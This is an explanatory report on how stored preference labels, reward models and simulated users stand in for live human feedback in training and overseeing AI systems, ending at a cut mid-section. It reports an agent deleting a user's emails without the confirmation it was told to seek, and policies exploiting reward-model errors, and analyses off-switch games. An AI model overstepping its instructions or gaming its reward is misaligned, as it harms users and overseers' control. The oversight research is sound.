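# How well preference data and reward models substitute for live human feedback in AI oversight

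## Live human feedback and what is used in its place

Developers train and supervise AI systems partly by having people judge what the systems produce, then adjusting the systems to match. Live human feedback is a judgement or correction that a person gives on what a system is doing now, in time to change what it does next. Because the systems produce far more than people can read, developers mostly use substitutes: preference labels that people gave earlier, written guidelines for paid raters, reward models that predict what raters would prefer, and language models that simulate users.

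*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) mentions a user who asked a chatbot for a pasta recipe and later told it that the recipe should be vegan. The user was pointing out a fault and adding a requirement that the first request had apparently left out. Because the conversation was still going, the chatbot could change the next recipe.

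A live user who doesn't eat cheese can respond to a pasta recipe with "please make it vegan." A stored preference label comes instead from a paid rater who, some months earlier, compared two pasta recipes and marked one as better. The developer keeps both recipes and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it, such as a liking for parmesan. A reward model trained on many such labels gives a new recipe a score, say 1.7, which estimates how much raters in general would like it. A simulated user is closer to live feedback because a second language model can write "please make it vegan" in ordinary words. But it will do so only if its instructions mention a vegan or it happens to generate the phrase, so the fact that this particular user doesn't eat cheese still has to come from another source.

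Even developers who collect real corrections may discard subjective ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered them out because they considered them useful for fitting a system to one user but unsuitable for training a system that serves everybody.

### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

The standard way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that receive higher rewards. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to each possible output y given an input x.

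A preference pair consists of one input, two outputs and a record of which output a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take their running example from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The second answer is clearly more up to date. However, Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the preferred answer in a pair is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

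The reward model learns from these pairs to score single outputs. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts words, and putting in its place a layer that yields one number. To connect the scores with human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

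Here r(x, A) is the score of output A for input x, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins in the same way. A reward of 1.7 therefore means nothing by itself, since adding five points to every score would not change any prediction.

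Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the loss

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

where the sum runs over n pairs, w is the output that the person preferred in each pair and l is the other one. If the model gives 88% to the choice that the person in fact made, the pair adds 0.13 to the sum of losses. If it gave that choice only 12%, the pair adds 2.13, so confident mistakes weigh heavily.

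In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips. They counted a tie as half a preference for each clip. When predicting which clip a person would prefer, they assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people keep making some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. They excluded pairs that a judge could not compare, so the data lost whatever had made those comparisons hard.

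Once the reward model exists, the policy trains against it. It does not train against the raw score, however. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who applied the method to text at OpenAI, used the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, ρ is the starting model, before reinforcement learning, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when training has made the output more likely than it was under ρ, so the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

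The penalty keeps the text coherent, preserves some variety, and holds the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model's scores are still valid. Without it, a policy that Ziegler and colleagues rewarded for cheerful text continued a passage about love with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". For summaries of news articles, they set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.1, on a scale where the starting model's rewards had a standard deviation of 1. An output that had become twenty times more likely therefore lost only 0.3 points.

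The formula also determines how much the penalty can limit the effect of an error in the reward model. The policy that maximises R gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model overrates an output by one point, then at β = 0.1 this policy makes that output exp(10), or about 22,000, times too likely relative to the others. Real runs stop short of this optimum (Ziegler and colleagues measured a considerable gap after their usual amount of training), but they push the policy towards it.

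### Why people cannot judge every output

Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their own experiments, people compared clips lasting one or two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Even so, people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

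Text takes longer to judge. In the 2019 experiments, the policy trained on 2 million episodes, each with one input and one output, while the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human labels. Suppose each judgement takes 30 seconds, which is probably low for someone reading a Reddit post and four summaries of it. Judging every episode would then take about 16,700 hours, while 60,000 labels would take 500. One person working full time would need roughly eight years to judge every episode and three months to provide the labels.

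The 500 hours do not include the time labellers spent on test questions used only for quality control, or the time spent by unreliable labellers, whose work was not used. Even so, the gap is more than thirtyfold.

A large company could pay for 16,700 hours of judging, but the expense would be hard to bear because it would recur with every run. Researchers change a setting, or repeat a run with a different random seed to see whether a result holds, and each time the policy produces 2 million new outputs. The reward model scores these for only the cost of computing. Human judging would also slow training. Ziegler and colleagues updated the summarising policy in batches of 512 episodes, so one person judging at the assumed speed would have held up the machines for more than four hours on each of about 3,900 batches. More judges would shorten the wait, but they would all have to stay on call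 for the whole run.

Stored labels are also expensive. Lambert calls a contract of around $500,000 a smaller one. A typical contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers can expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

### Two meanings of "online"

Research papers often describe a training method as online, but the word can mean two different things. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, call learning online when the source of preferences "or its approximator" can score the current policy's outputs during training. The approximator is usually a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues used the term online data collection for a process in which people kept labelling new outputs while the policy changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model on those labels.

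The same experiment can be online under one usage and offline under the other. Ziegler and colleagues also ran an offline version, in which people labelled only outputs from the starting model and the reward model then stayed fixed. The policy still generated its 2 million outputs during the run, and the reward model scored each new output. This is online learning by the definition of Gao and colleagues, even though no human judged the policy's outputs after the first episode.

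It is safer to specify where the outputs come from and who judges them. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the current policy, regardless of who or what scores them. Fresh labels are human judgements of outputs from the current policy or a very recent version of it.

| Arrangement | Outputs under judgement | Judge during training | Human feedback on present behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labels alone | From an earlier or a different model | None; the labels already exist | No |
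| On-policy data with a fixed reward model | From the current policy | The reward model | No |
| Fresh labels | From the current or a very recent policy | People, on a sample | Yes, after a delay |
| Live correction | From the system in use | The person using or watching it | Yes, at once |

Fresh labels take effect only after a delay. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers trained the reward model once before the policy's first episode and nineteen more times during the policy's training, so a label had no effect until the next retraining. Developers who buy labels in weekly batches wait longer. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for labels on outputs from the current family of models, which may include an older checkpoint.

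The distinction matters whenever someone reports that online training did better than offline training. The gain may come from letting the policy practise on its own outputs, or from having people look again. Only in the second case does the result bear on the value of human feedback. (Both early teams found some benefit from fresh labels, though in the 2019 work it appeared in summarising and not in the simpler writing tasks.)

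### What a person on the spot can do

A person watching a system work can see its current behavior, say what is wrong and answer questions about it, change the standard the system is judged by, and stop the process. A substitute may do some of these well and others badly, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to show whether it can replace the person.

Seeing the model's current behaviour matters because training changes it. A reward model trained on the starting model's outputs has to score outputs from a policy that has moved away from them, and Ziegler and colleagues expected its scores to become less accurate as a result. The KL penalty limits this movement, but someone still has to look at the policy's new outputs to check whether the reward model scores them correctly.

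A person giving live feedback can say what is wrong with an answer. In a programming example like those Don-Yehiya and colleagues constructed for their tests, a user wants to delete inactive accounts from a database, but the faulty answer omits the condition that limits the deletion to those accounts, so the command would delete every user. A person can give the remedy (put the condition back), describe the problem (this deletes everyone), or just say that the answer is wrong. A preference pair contains less information than any of these responses because it records only that another answer was better, which could be true whether both answers were fine or both were dangerous.

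Preference data loses much of the detail in people's judgments. Lambert describes early projects in which people used an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred one of two answers, but developers trained the reward model only on which answer raters preferred. Ziegler and colleagues found that raters choosing among four summaries, each with some defect, had to trade accuracy against coverage and grammar in a single choice. Even the researchers agreed on the best of the four only about 60% of the time. They suggested asking raters to describe the problem or propose a correction instead. A live rater can also say which defect decided the choice, which a stored preference label does not record.

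The vegan user changed the standard in one sentence, but the researchers in the 2019 summarisation experiment did not change theirs. They instructed raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. The final policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers had wanted something better than copying, but they didn't notice it in time to penalise it.

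Raters gave fresh labels on the policy's recent outputs throughout the run, but their standard did not change, because they had no reason to change it and the researchers, who did, were not watching closely enough. Fresh labels can therefore show how the policy currently behaves without revising what counts as good. Changing the standard also causes problems. When the same team tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, the scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing outputs, so scores from different weeks were no longer comparable.

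Stopping is the simplest of the four and the easiest to leave out of a design. During the 2019 work, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still produced fluent text, but it was now being trained to produce whatever raters liked least. Because the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the error only after the run had finished. The raters could see what was happening but couldn't stop it. Ziegler and colleagues proposed a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any rater stop the run.

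A person can also be present, understand what is going wrong, and still be unable to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, gave an autonomous agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports her account that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was operating. She had tried the agent on a small set of messages first, and the instruction that worked there failed on her full inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while a speaker at an industry congress said that the whole inbox was deleted.

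IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's messages afterwards, which included "You're right to be upset" and a promise that it would not happen again. A system that accepts correction would reply this way, but the director's order to stop had not taken effect until she reached the machine. Live feedback is only as useful as the connection between the person and the process, so a comparison that takes this connection for granted overstates the value of live feedback.

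### Training signals in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three forms of reinforcement learning for finished language models: from human feedback, from verifiable rewards and from rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. A rubric is a list of criteria for tasks that have no single right answer.

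*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which deals with feedback on student essays, describes how to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion is a yes-or-no item with a weight. An AI judge (a language model prompted to assess outputs) marks every item separately, and the reward combines the marks according to their weights. A rubric for the pasta recipe might give a weight of 3 to the absence of animal products and a weight of 1 to stated quantities. A recipe with parmesan and exact quantities would then earn 1 point out of 4, and the marks would show that it lost the other 3 for containing an animal product. This is an advantage over a preference score, which comes without reasons. But someone has to think of vegans before the run begins, and the judge has to mark the items correctly.

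Each kind of signal is useful for some tasks where the others are not. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply to almost any task but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Recent technical reports from developers describe mixtures of rubrics, AI judges and programmed checks. All of these can score the policy's current outputs at any hour without a person looking at them.

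Preference data is still used in training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training corpus, but does not state how much there was or whether people or models supplied the preferences. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, a product head at Scale AI, one of the largest companies selling training data, told Kantrowitz (2026) that reinforcement learning as a whole made up more than half of the firm's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. He was describing his own company's business and spoke mostly about simulated environments in which models practise tasks, so his account does not show how much human preference data is still used. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models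 is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

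## What theory says is lost when feedback is collected in advance

Raters finish labeling before the policy has produced most of the outputs their labels will help judge. The theoretical reasons to expect a loss from this all depend on assumptions that hold in some kinds of training but not others.

### A rare fault that training makes common

Suppose that 1% of the starting model's outputs contain a particular fault, such as an invented source. The reward model scores a faulty output higher than a sound one every time, but ranks all other pairs correctly. Developers test it on random pairs of the starting model's outputs, comparing its choices with those of careful people. The chance that exactly one output in a pair is faulty is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, so the reward model's choices match people's about 98% of the time, which looks excellent.

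The developers now use the reward model to choose outputs, most simply by sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Every faulty output scores higher than every sound one, so the chosen output is faulty whenever the sample contains at least one faulty output. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 outputs, 50% for 69 and 63% for 100.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a reward model's errors much more. Suppose the reward model gives all sound outputs the same score and all faulty ones one point more. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of a faulty output by exp(1/β). If 1% of outputs were faulty before training, about 99.6% are faulty afterward at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5 only about 7% are, but the heavier penalty also weakens what the policy learns from the reward model's correct scores.

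Retesting the reward model on the new policy's outputs may not reveal the problem. When half of the outputs are faulty, half of the pairs mix a faulty output with a sound one, and accuracy falls to 50%. Once 99.6% are faulty, almost every pair contains two faulty outputs, and accuracy is back above 99%. A person who read a single output with the fault in mind would probably notice it. Fresh comparisons would help most while the fault was still spreading, because mixed pairs are common then.

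*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a general form of the argument. It bounds the gap between the reward that the learned model predicts for a policy and the reward that the policy actually earns. The bound depends on the reward model's error on the kind of output it was trained on, magnified by a coverage coefficient that measures how far the policy has moved away from those outputs. In the example, if the fault makes an output one point worse but the reward model scores it one point better, the error on that output is two points. The average error is 0.02 points over the starting model's outputs and 1.99 points, about a hundred times as much, over the outputs of the policy trained at β = 0.1.

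Regret is the shortfall from the best available policy. Here it is almost a full point, because a policy without the fault was available. Low error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee low regret. Training can still go well when the coefficient is large, because the bound is only a ceiling and a policy can move a long way towards outputs that the reward model happens to score correctly.

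The reward model's consistent error in this example needs an explanation, because about 1,200 of 60,000 random pairs would be mixed, and a flexible model could learn from those if people had labelled them correctly. Perhaps the raters made the same mistake because nobody looked up the sources. Or the reward model may be unable to represent what people want, so that fitting it means accepting errors somewhere, and errors on rare outputs add least to the training loss. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that in this second case the whole process may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

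The fault may also be rarer. If it appeared in one output in 10,000, those 60,000 pairs would include only about 12 mixed pairs, and a reward model could easily fail to learn from so few. The best policy at β = 0.1 would still produce the fault 69% of the time.

Imitation learning in robotics, where a system copies recorded human actions, has a similar problem. Small departures from the recordings lead the system into situations that the recordings don't contain, where it makes further mistakes. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy called DAgger. Researchers let the learner act, collect the right human action for the situations it reached, and retrain it on the enlarged dataset. This method needs new labels, so people have to remain available for as long as the learner is changing.

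### Distrusting outputs that the data barely cover

Pessimistic methods are meant to provide some of this protection without further human feedback, by marking down outputs whose quality the data leave uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible responses. One has a slightly higher estimated reward, but that estimate is much less certain. Ordinary training picks that response because it treats the estimate as the truth, although the other is the more reasonable choice.

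Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, rearranged, gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train the policy directly by putting its own probabilities into the preference loss. This saves a step but adds no information about outputs missing from the data, and long training can leave the policy worse than the model it started from.

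Barla and colleagues divide the preference pairs into separate subsets and train a policy on each, with a small adjustment that makes its estimates more conservative. Apart from a correction for each prompt, they then give each output the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose three policies give one answer probabilities of 40%, 35% and 2%, and another answer 20%, 22% and 18%. The first answer has the higher average, but the combined policy gives the second a higher probability because its lowest value is 18%, compared with 2% for the first.

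The guarantee for ordinary DPO requires data that cover every policy training might consider, so one badly covered region can spoil the result. The pessimistic version is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover others poorly. Earlier pessimistic methods had similar guarantees, but they required knowing how the dataset's outputs were generated or having a model known to resemble their source. Developers often lack this knowledge when another company's model wrote the outputs. The new proof still assumes a finite set of prompts and responses, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Barla and colleagues also report improvements over DPO on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but the proof doesn't cover these models.

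Pessimism helps more when data is sparse than when raters share a mistake. With the one-in-10,000 fault, each of five subsets would contain two or three mixed pairs, and policies trained on them might well disagree. But if raters consistently approved of invented sources, every subset would contain the same mistake and the policies would agree on the wrong answer. Pessimism also penalizes a good output that is unlike anything in the data as much as a bad one.

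### Why a fixed reward gives no reason to ask

Even accurate labels leave some doubt about what people want, and a system can reduce that doubt while working with them. Theorists study this with assistance games, in which a person and a system act in the same setting and share a reward function that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a version in which the system starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities by observing the person.

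Their example is a robot that helps someone make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes one of each. The robot can then infer only that θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, with every value in that range equally likely.

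Suppose a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot working alone does best by acting as though θ equals its average, here 1/2, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. If it could ask for θ first, it would make 90 staples when θ was below 4/9 and 90 paperclips when θ was above 5/9. This would raise the average result to 53.3, so asking would be worthwhile if it reduced the result by less than 3.3. When the robot can't ask, its remaining uncertainty about θ doesn't affect what it does.

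RLHF with a frozen reward model also collects all the human input before training the policy. The reward model gives each output a single score, even where the labels left the preference unsettled, and no answer from a user can change its scoring.

A chatbot trained this way may still ask questions. If raters liked replies that began by asking about dietary needs, the reward model will score such questions highly, and the chatbot may well ask whether a pasta recipe should be vegan. The user's answer helps the chatbot meet the raters' standard but doesn't help anyone discover that the standard was wrong.

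The paperclip example also shows that people have reason to act differently when they know a system is learning from them. At θ = 0.49, someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one paperclip and one staple, worth 1.00. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person made one of each instead, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would give up 0.02 and gain 4.1 from the robot's output. A rater comparing two outputs for a model to be trained months later has little opportunity to teach in this way.

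The case for deferring to a person has the same structure. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered a robot in *The Off-Switch Game* that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot believes the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the person stops the plan exactly when it is harmful. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once when e is below 40%.

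Now suppose the robot is certain the plan is worth 2. Waiting can't be worth more than 2, and any chance that the person stops the plan by mistake makes waiting worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is the best choice for a robot certain of the goal only if the person is perfectly rational. An agent that treated a frozen reward model's scores as the true goal would be in this position, however wrong the scores were.

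When the original analysis went beyond perfectly rational people, it assumed normally distributed uncertainty and one simple kind of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended it to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also assumed a person of limited rationality and again found that the system must be uncertain about what the person wants if it is to leave its switch alone. This uncertainty isn't sufficient, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

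### What an uncertain system has to know about people

Assistance games are hard to solve. The paperclip game can be treated as a single planning problem with one hidden state for every combination of a world state and a possible goal, which is far easier to solve than a general problem with two separate decision-makers. But someone talking to a chatbot could want almost anything, so their possible goals can't all be listed. The calculation also assumes that the person and the robot follow strategies worked out for both of them in advance, which real users won't do.

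*Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, notes that researchers had explored these games only in simple settings. It names two obstacles, which are planning and the need for an accurate model of how users behave. The theory of learning such games has progressed, however. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, claims the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly.

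The need for a model of the person is harder to avoid, because a system that misunderstands why people act can draw the wrong conclusion from every action. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still finding out what they like. In each round the person proposes an option, the robot decides which option to carry out, and only the person sees how good it was. For example, someone might try a new desk layout, have one bad day with it and return to the old layout for good. A robot that assumes the person already knows which layout is best will copy their most frequent choice, and the two can remain stuck with the worse layout forever. A robot that allows for learning makes the person try both layouts several times before it relies on their choices.

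The same study found that a person who chooses well alone isn't always the easiest to help. A person who stays with an option after a success and switches after a failure will, when working alone, keep wasting a fixed share of the rounds. But when each result is either a success or a failure, the person's next proposal reveals the last result exactly, so a suitable robot can do as well as if it saw the results itself.

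These findings count against stored labels as well as careless assistants. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes a person with settled preferences and a particular pattern of random error, and a label from someone who had not yet made up their mind stays in the dataset unchanged. An assistance system has a chance to observe the person again, but it may also do more harm in the meantime because it acts on its estimate while it learns. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that slight errors in an inferred reward can have catastrophic results, and instead develops assistance based on empowerment, which roughly means increasing a person's influence over what happens.

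Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot less certain than its evidence warranted gave it a stronger incentive to wait but reduced its value to the person, and the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. The theorems also concern an agent that keeps explicit probabilities for possible goals and plans with them. Training a language model to score well doesn't guarantee that it does either, so adding an off switch or a habit of asking questions to an ordinary chatbot doesn't make the guarantees apply.

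Asking a limited number of well-chosen questions is a compromise that takes less human effort. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that learns to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. It asks mostly about the kinds of situations where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses between requests for approval, correction or demonstration based on what it has learned from each and how much effort each takes from the person. The method worked in simulation, under the assumption that any answer is immediate and accurate. Once the budget for questions runs out, this robot too stops asking and acts on a fixed penalty.

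### Praise that depends on what the learner did before

A parent may praise a child for reading a simple sentence aloud but expect a page a year later, because the child's ability has changed. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people treat artificial learners the same way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After each step, the workers moved a slider between punishment and praise, recorded as a number from −50 to 50.

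The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two rounds, each dog crossed the forbidden area, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On average, workers who had seen the dog cross the forbidden area praised the first step of this detour (9.8), while those who had already seen the detour (−18.3) or the best route (−10.8) punished it. Individual ratings varied widely, and the last two groups didn't differ reliably from each other.

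MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the total to expect from following the current policy from the start. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action's advantage, Q − V, is about 5 for a learner that almost always takes the worst action and about −5 for one that almost always takes the best. Praise for the best action also fades as the learner adopts it. If the learner takes the best action with probability p and otherwise takes the worst, the best action's advantage is 10 − 10p, which falls to zero once the learner always takes it.

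Their algorithm, COACH, treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of this advantage. The older method TAMER treats it as an estimate of a fixed reward for the action, so praise can make an action less likely. In one demonstration with TAMER, the trainer rewarded a wheeled robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single, weaker reward for this, which lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely. One of the researchers did all the training in these robot tests, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with ordinary users.

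A stored rating of 9.8 for the detour would therefore mislead anyone who used it to train a dog that already knew the best route. Ratings on an absolute scale are especially prone to this problem, which may help explain why 1-to-10 scores drifted when Ziegler and colleagues tried them.

Preference pairs avoid much of the problem. When a rater compares two actions in the same situation, V(s) is the same for both and cancels. In the example with totals of 0, 5 and 10, the praise for the middle action changes but the order of the actions doesn't. The training algorithm can also supply the moving baseline. Proximal policy optimisation, a common choice for RLHF, uses a second estimate of expected reward, called a value function, to reduce the variance of its updates, as Liu and colleagues explain. An output that scores 5 is better than expected when the policy usually scores 2, and worse than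 expected when it usually scores 8. Fixed scores can therefore produce praise that fades as the policy improves, which a single label can't record.

The reply works best when each output is self-contained, like a summary. In a long task, Q also depends on what the policy will do next. Opening an unfamiliar programming tool is a good step for a system that can use it and a waste of time for one that can't, so a comparison made for last year's model may rank two steps wrongly for this year's. A trainer who is present can also decide which weakness the learner should work on first and signal that with strong praise or punishment, information that a stored comparison doesn't include.

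### One score for people who want different things

Labels can lose information even if the policy never changes and every rater is careful. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. Raters in one well-known dataset chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but a reward model trained on the combined labels doesn't receive the criterion as an input.

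The main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developers ask customers which content they prefer. One option is information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

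Comparisons record which option a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose 80% of customers are rich and advice on writing essays is worth 1 to everyone, while information about a grant is worth 10 to the other 20% and nothing to the rich. The grant information is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the essay advice, yet the essay advice wins 80% of comparisons. The reward model that best fits the data therefore scores essay advice higher by log 4, or about 1.39 points. Training then exaggerates the majority's view. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of essay advice over grant information by 4¹⁰, about a million.

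Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, the learned scores rank outputs by a voting rule called Borda count. Here, an output's Borda count is the average chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Collecting more data would only make the estimate of this ranking more precise.

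The voting rule also gives people a reason to lie. Someone whose favourite output has one strong rival can help the favourite by voting against the rival in every comparison, even against outputs they think are worse. Paid raters usually have little to gain from this, but customers who care how a product behaves may have more.

Asking people how much each output is worth to them would preserve the intensity of their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on these values recovers their average, which in the example is 2 for the grant and 1 for the essays. But people must share a scale and use it consistently over time, which the raters in the 2019 work did not manage.

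Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy keeps the comparisons but estimates a range of possible scores for each output. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that raters applied different criteria. On the combined data about helpfulness and harm, the method identified the conflict without information about which labels belonged to which criterion. Developers can then choose cautiously, for instance by marking down outputs with a wide range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that this made the reward model much less likely to favour answers in which a user had tricked a chatbot into helping with something harmful. For the grant, however, a wide range shows only that some students care a great deal, not whether the student now asking is one of them. A cautious rule might even remove the information because opinions about it differ.

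When a student tells the chatbot that her family can't afford the fees, she supplies the missing context, and the chatbot can use it in its next answer. Her feedback helps because the system applies it to her own conversation. The customers in the illustration also used the chatbot, and if its developers pool her correction anonymously with everyone else's, she will be outvoted again.

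## What annotation records show: guidelines, raters and disagreement

Before a rater compares two outputs, a developer has chosen the rater, written the instructions and decided which parts of the rater's answer to keep. Published records show how much a label depends on these choices and on the individual rater.

### How a label is made

Ziegler and colleagues told their raters in short instructions that a good summary of a Reddit post is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that isn't in the post. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves, so raters learned part of the standard from examples. Scale AI, which provided the raters, first taught the task to a few trusted people and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these comparisons into the real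 work as test questions and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

A check like this measures whether a freelancer agrees with the trusted raters. If the trusted raters all take the same shortcut, a freelancer who takes it will pass, and a more careful one may fail. The test questions also came from the starting model, so they became less like the real work as training changed the policy's outputs. Because the researchers wanted fresh labels quickly throughout the run, the reward model had already trained on some bad labels by the time Scale caught the people who gave them.

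*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more elaborate process for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors. Candidates had to write good replies to delicate requests. They were also tested on how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. During labelling, the contractors could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room, where the researchers could explain or adjust the standard.

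For each request, a contractor scored four to nine outputs from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about each one (such as whether it gave harmful advice) and then ranked them, with ties allowed. Without ties, ranking four outputs yields 6 preference pairs and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model learned only from these pairs. The yes-or-no answers, which came closest to recording a reason for the ranking, were used to evaluate the models. Because one contractor supplied the whole ranking, a single misreading of the request could spoil every pair drawn from it.

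### How guidelines settle a conflict

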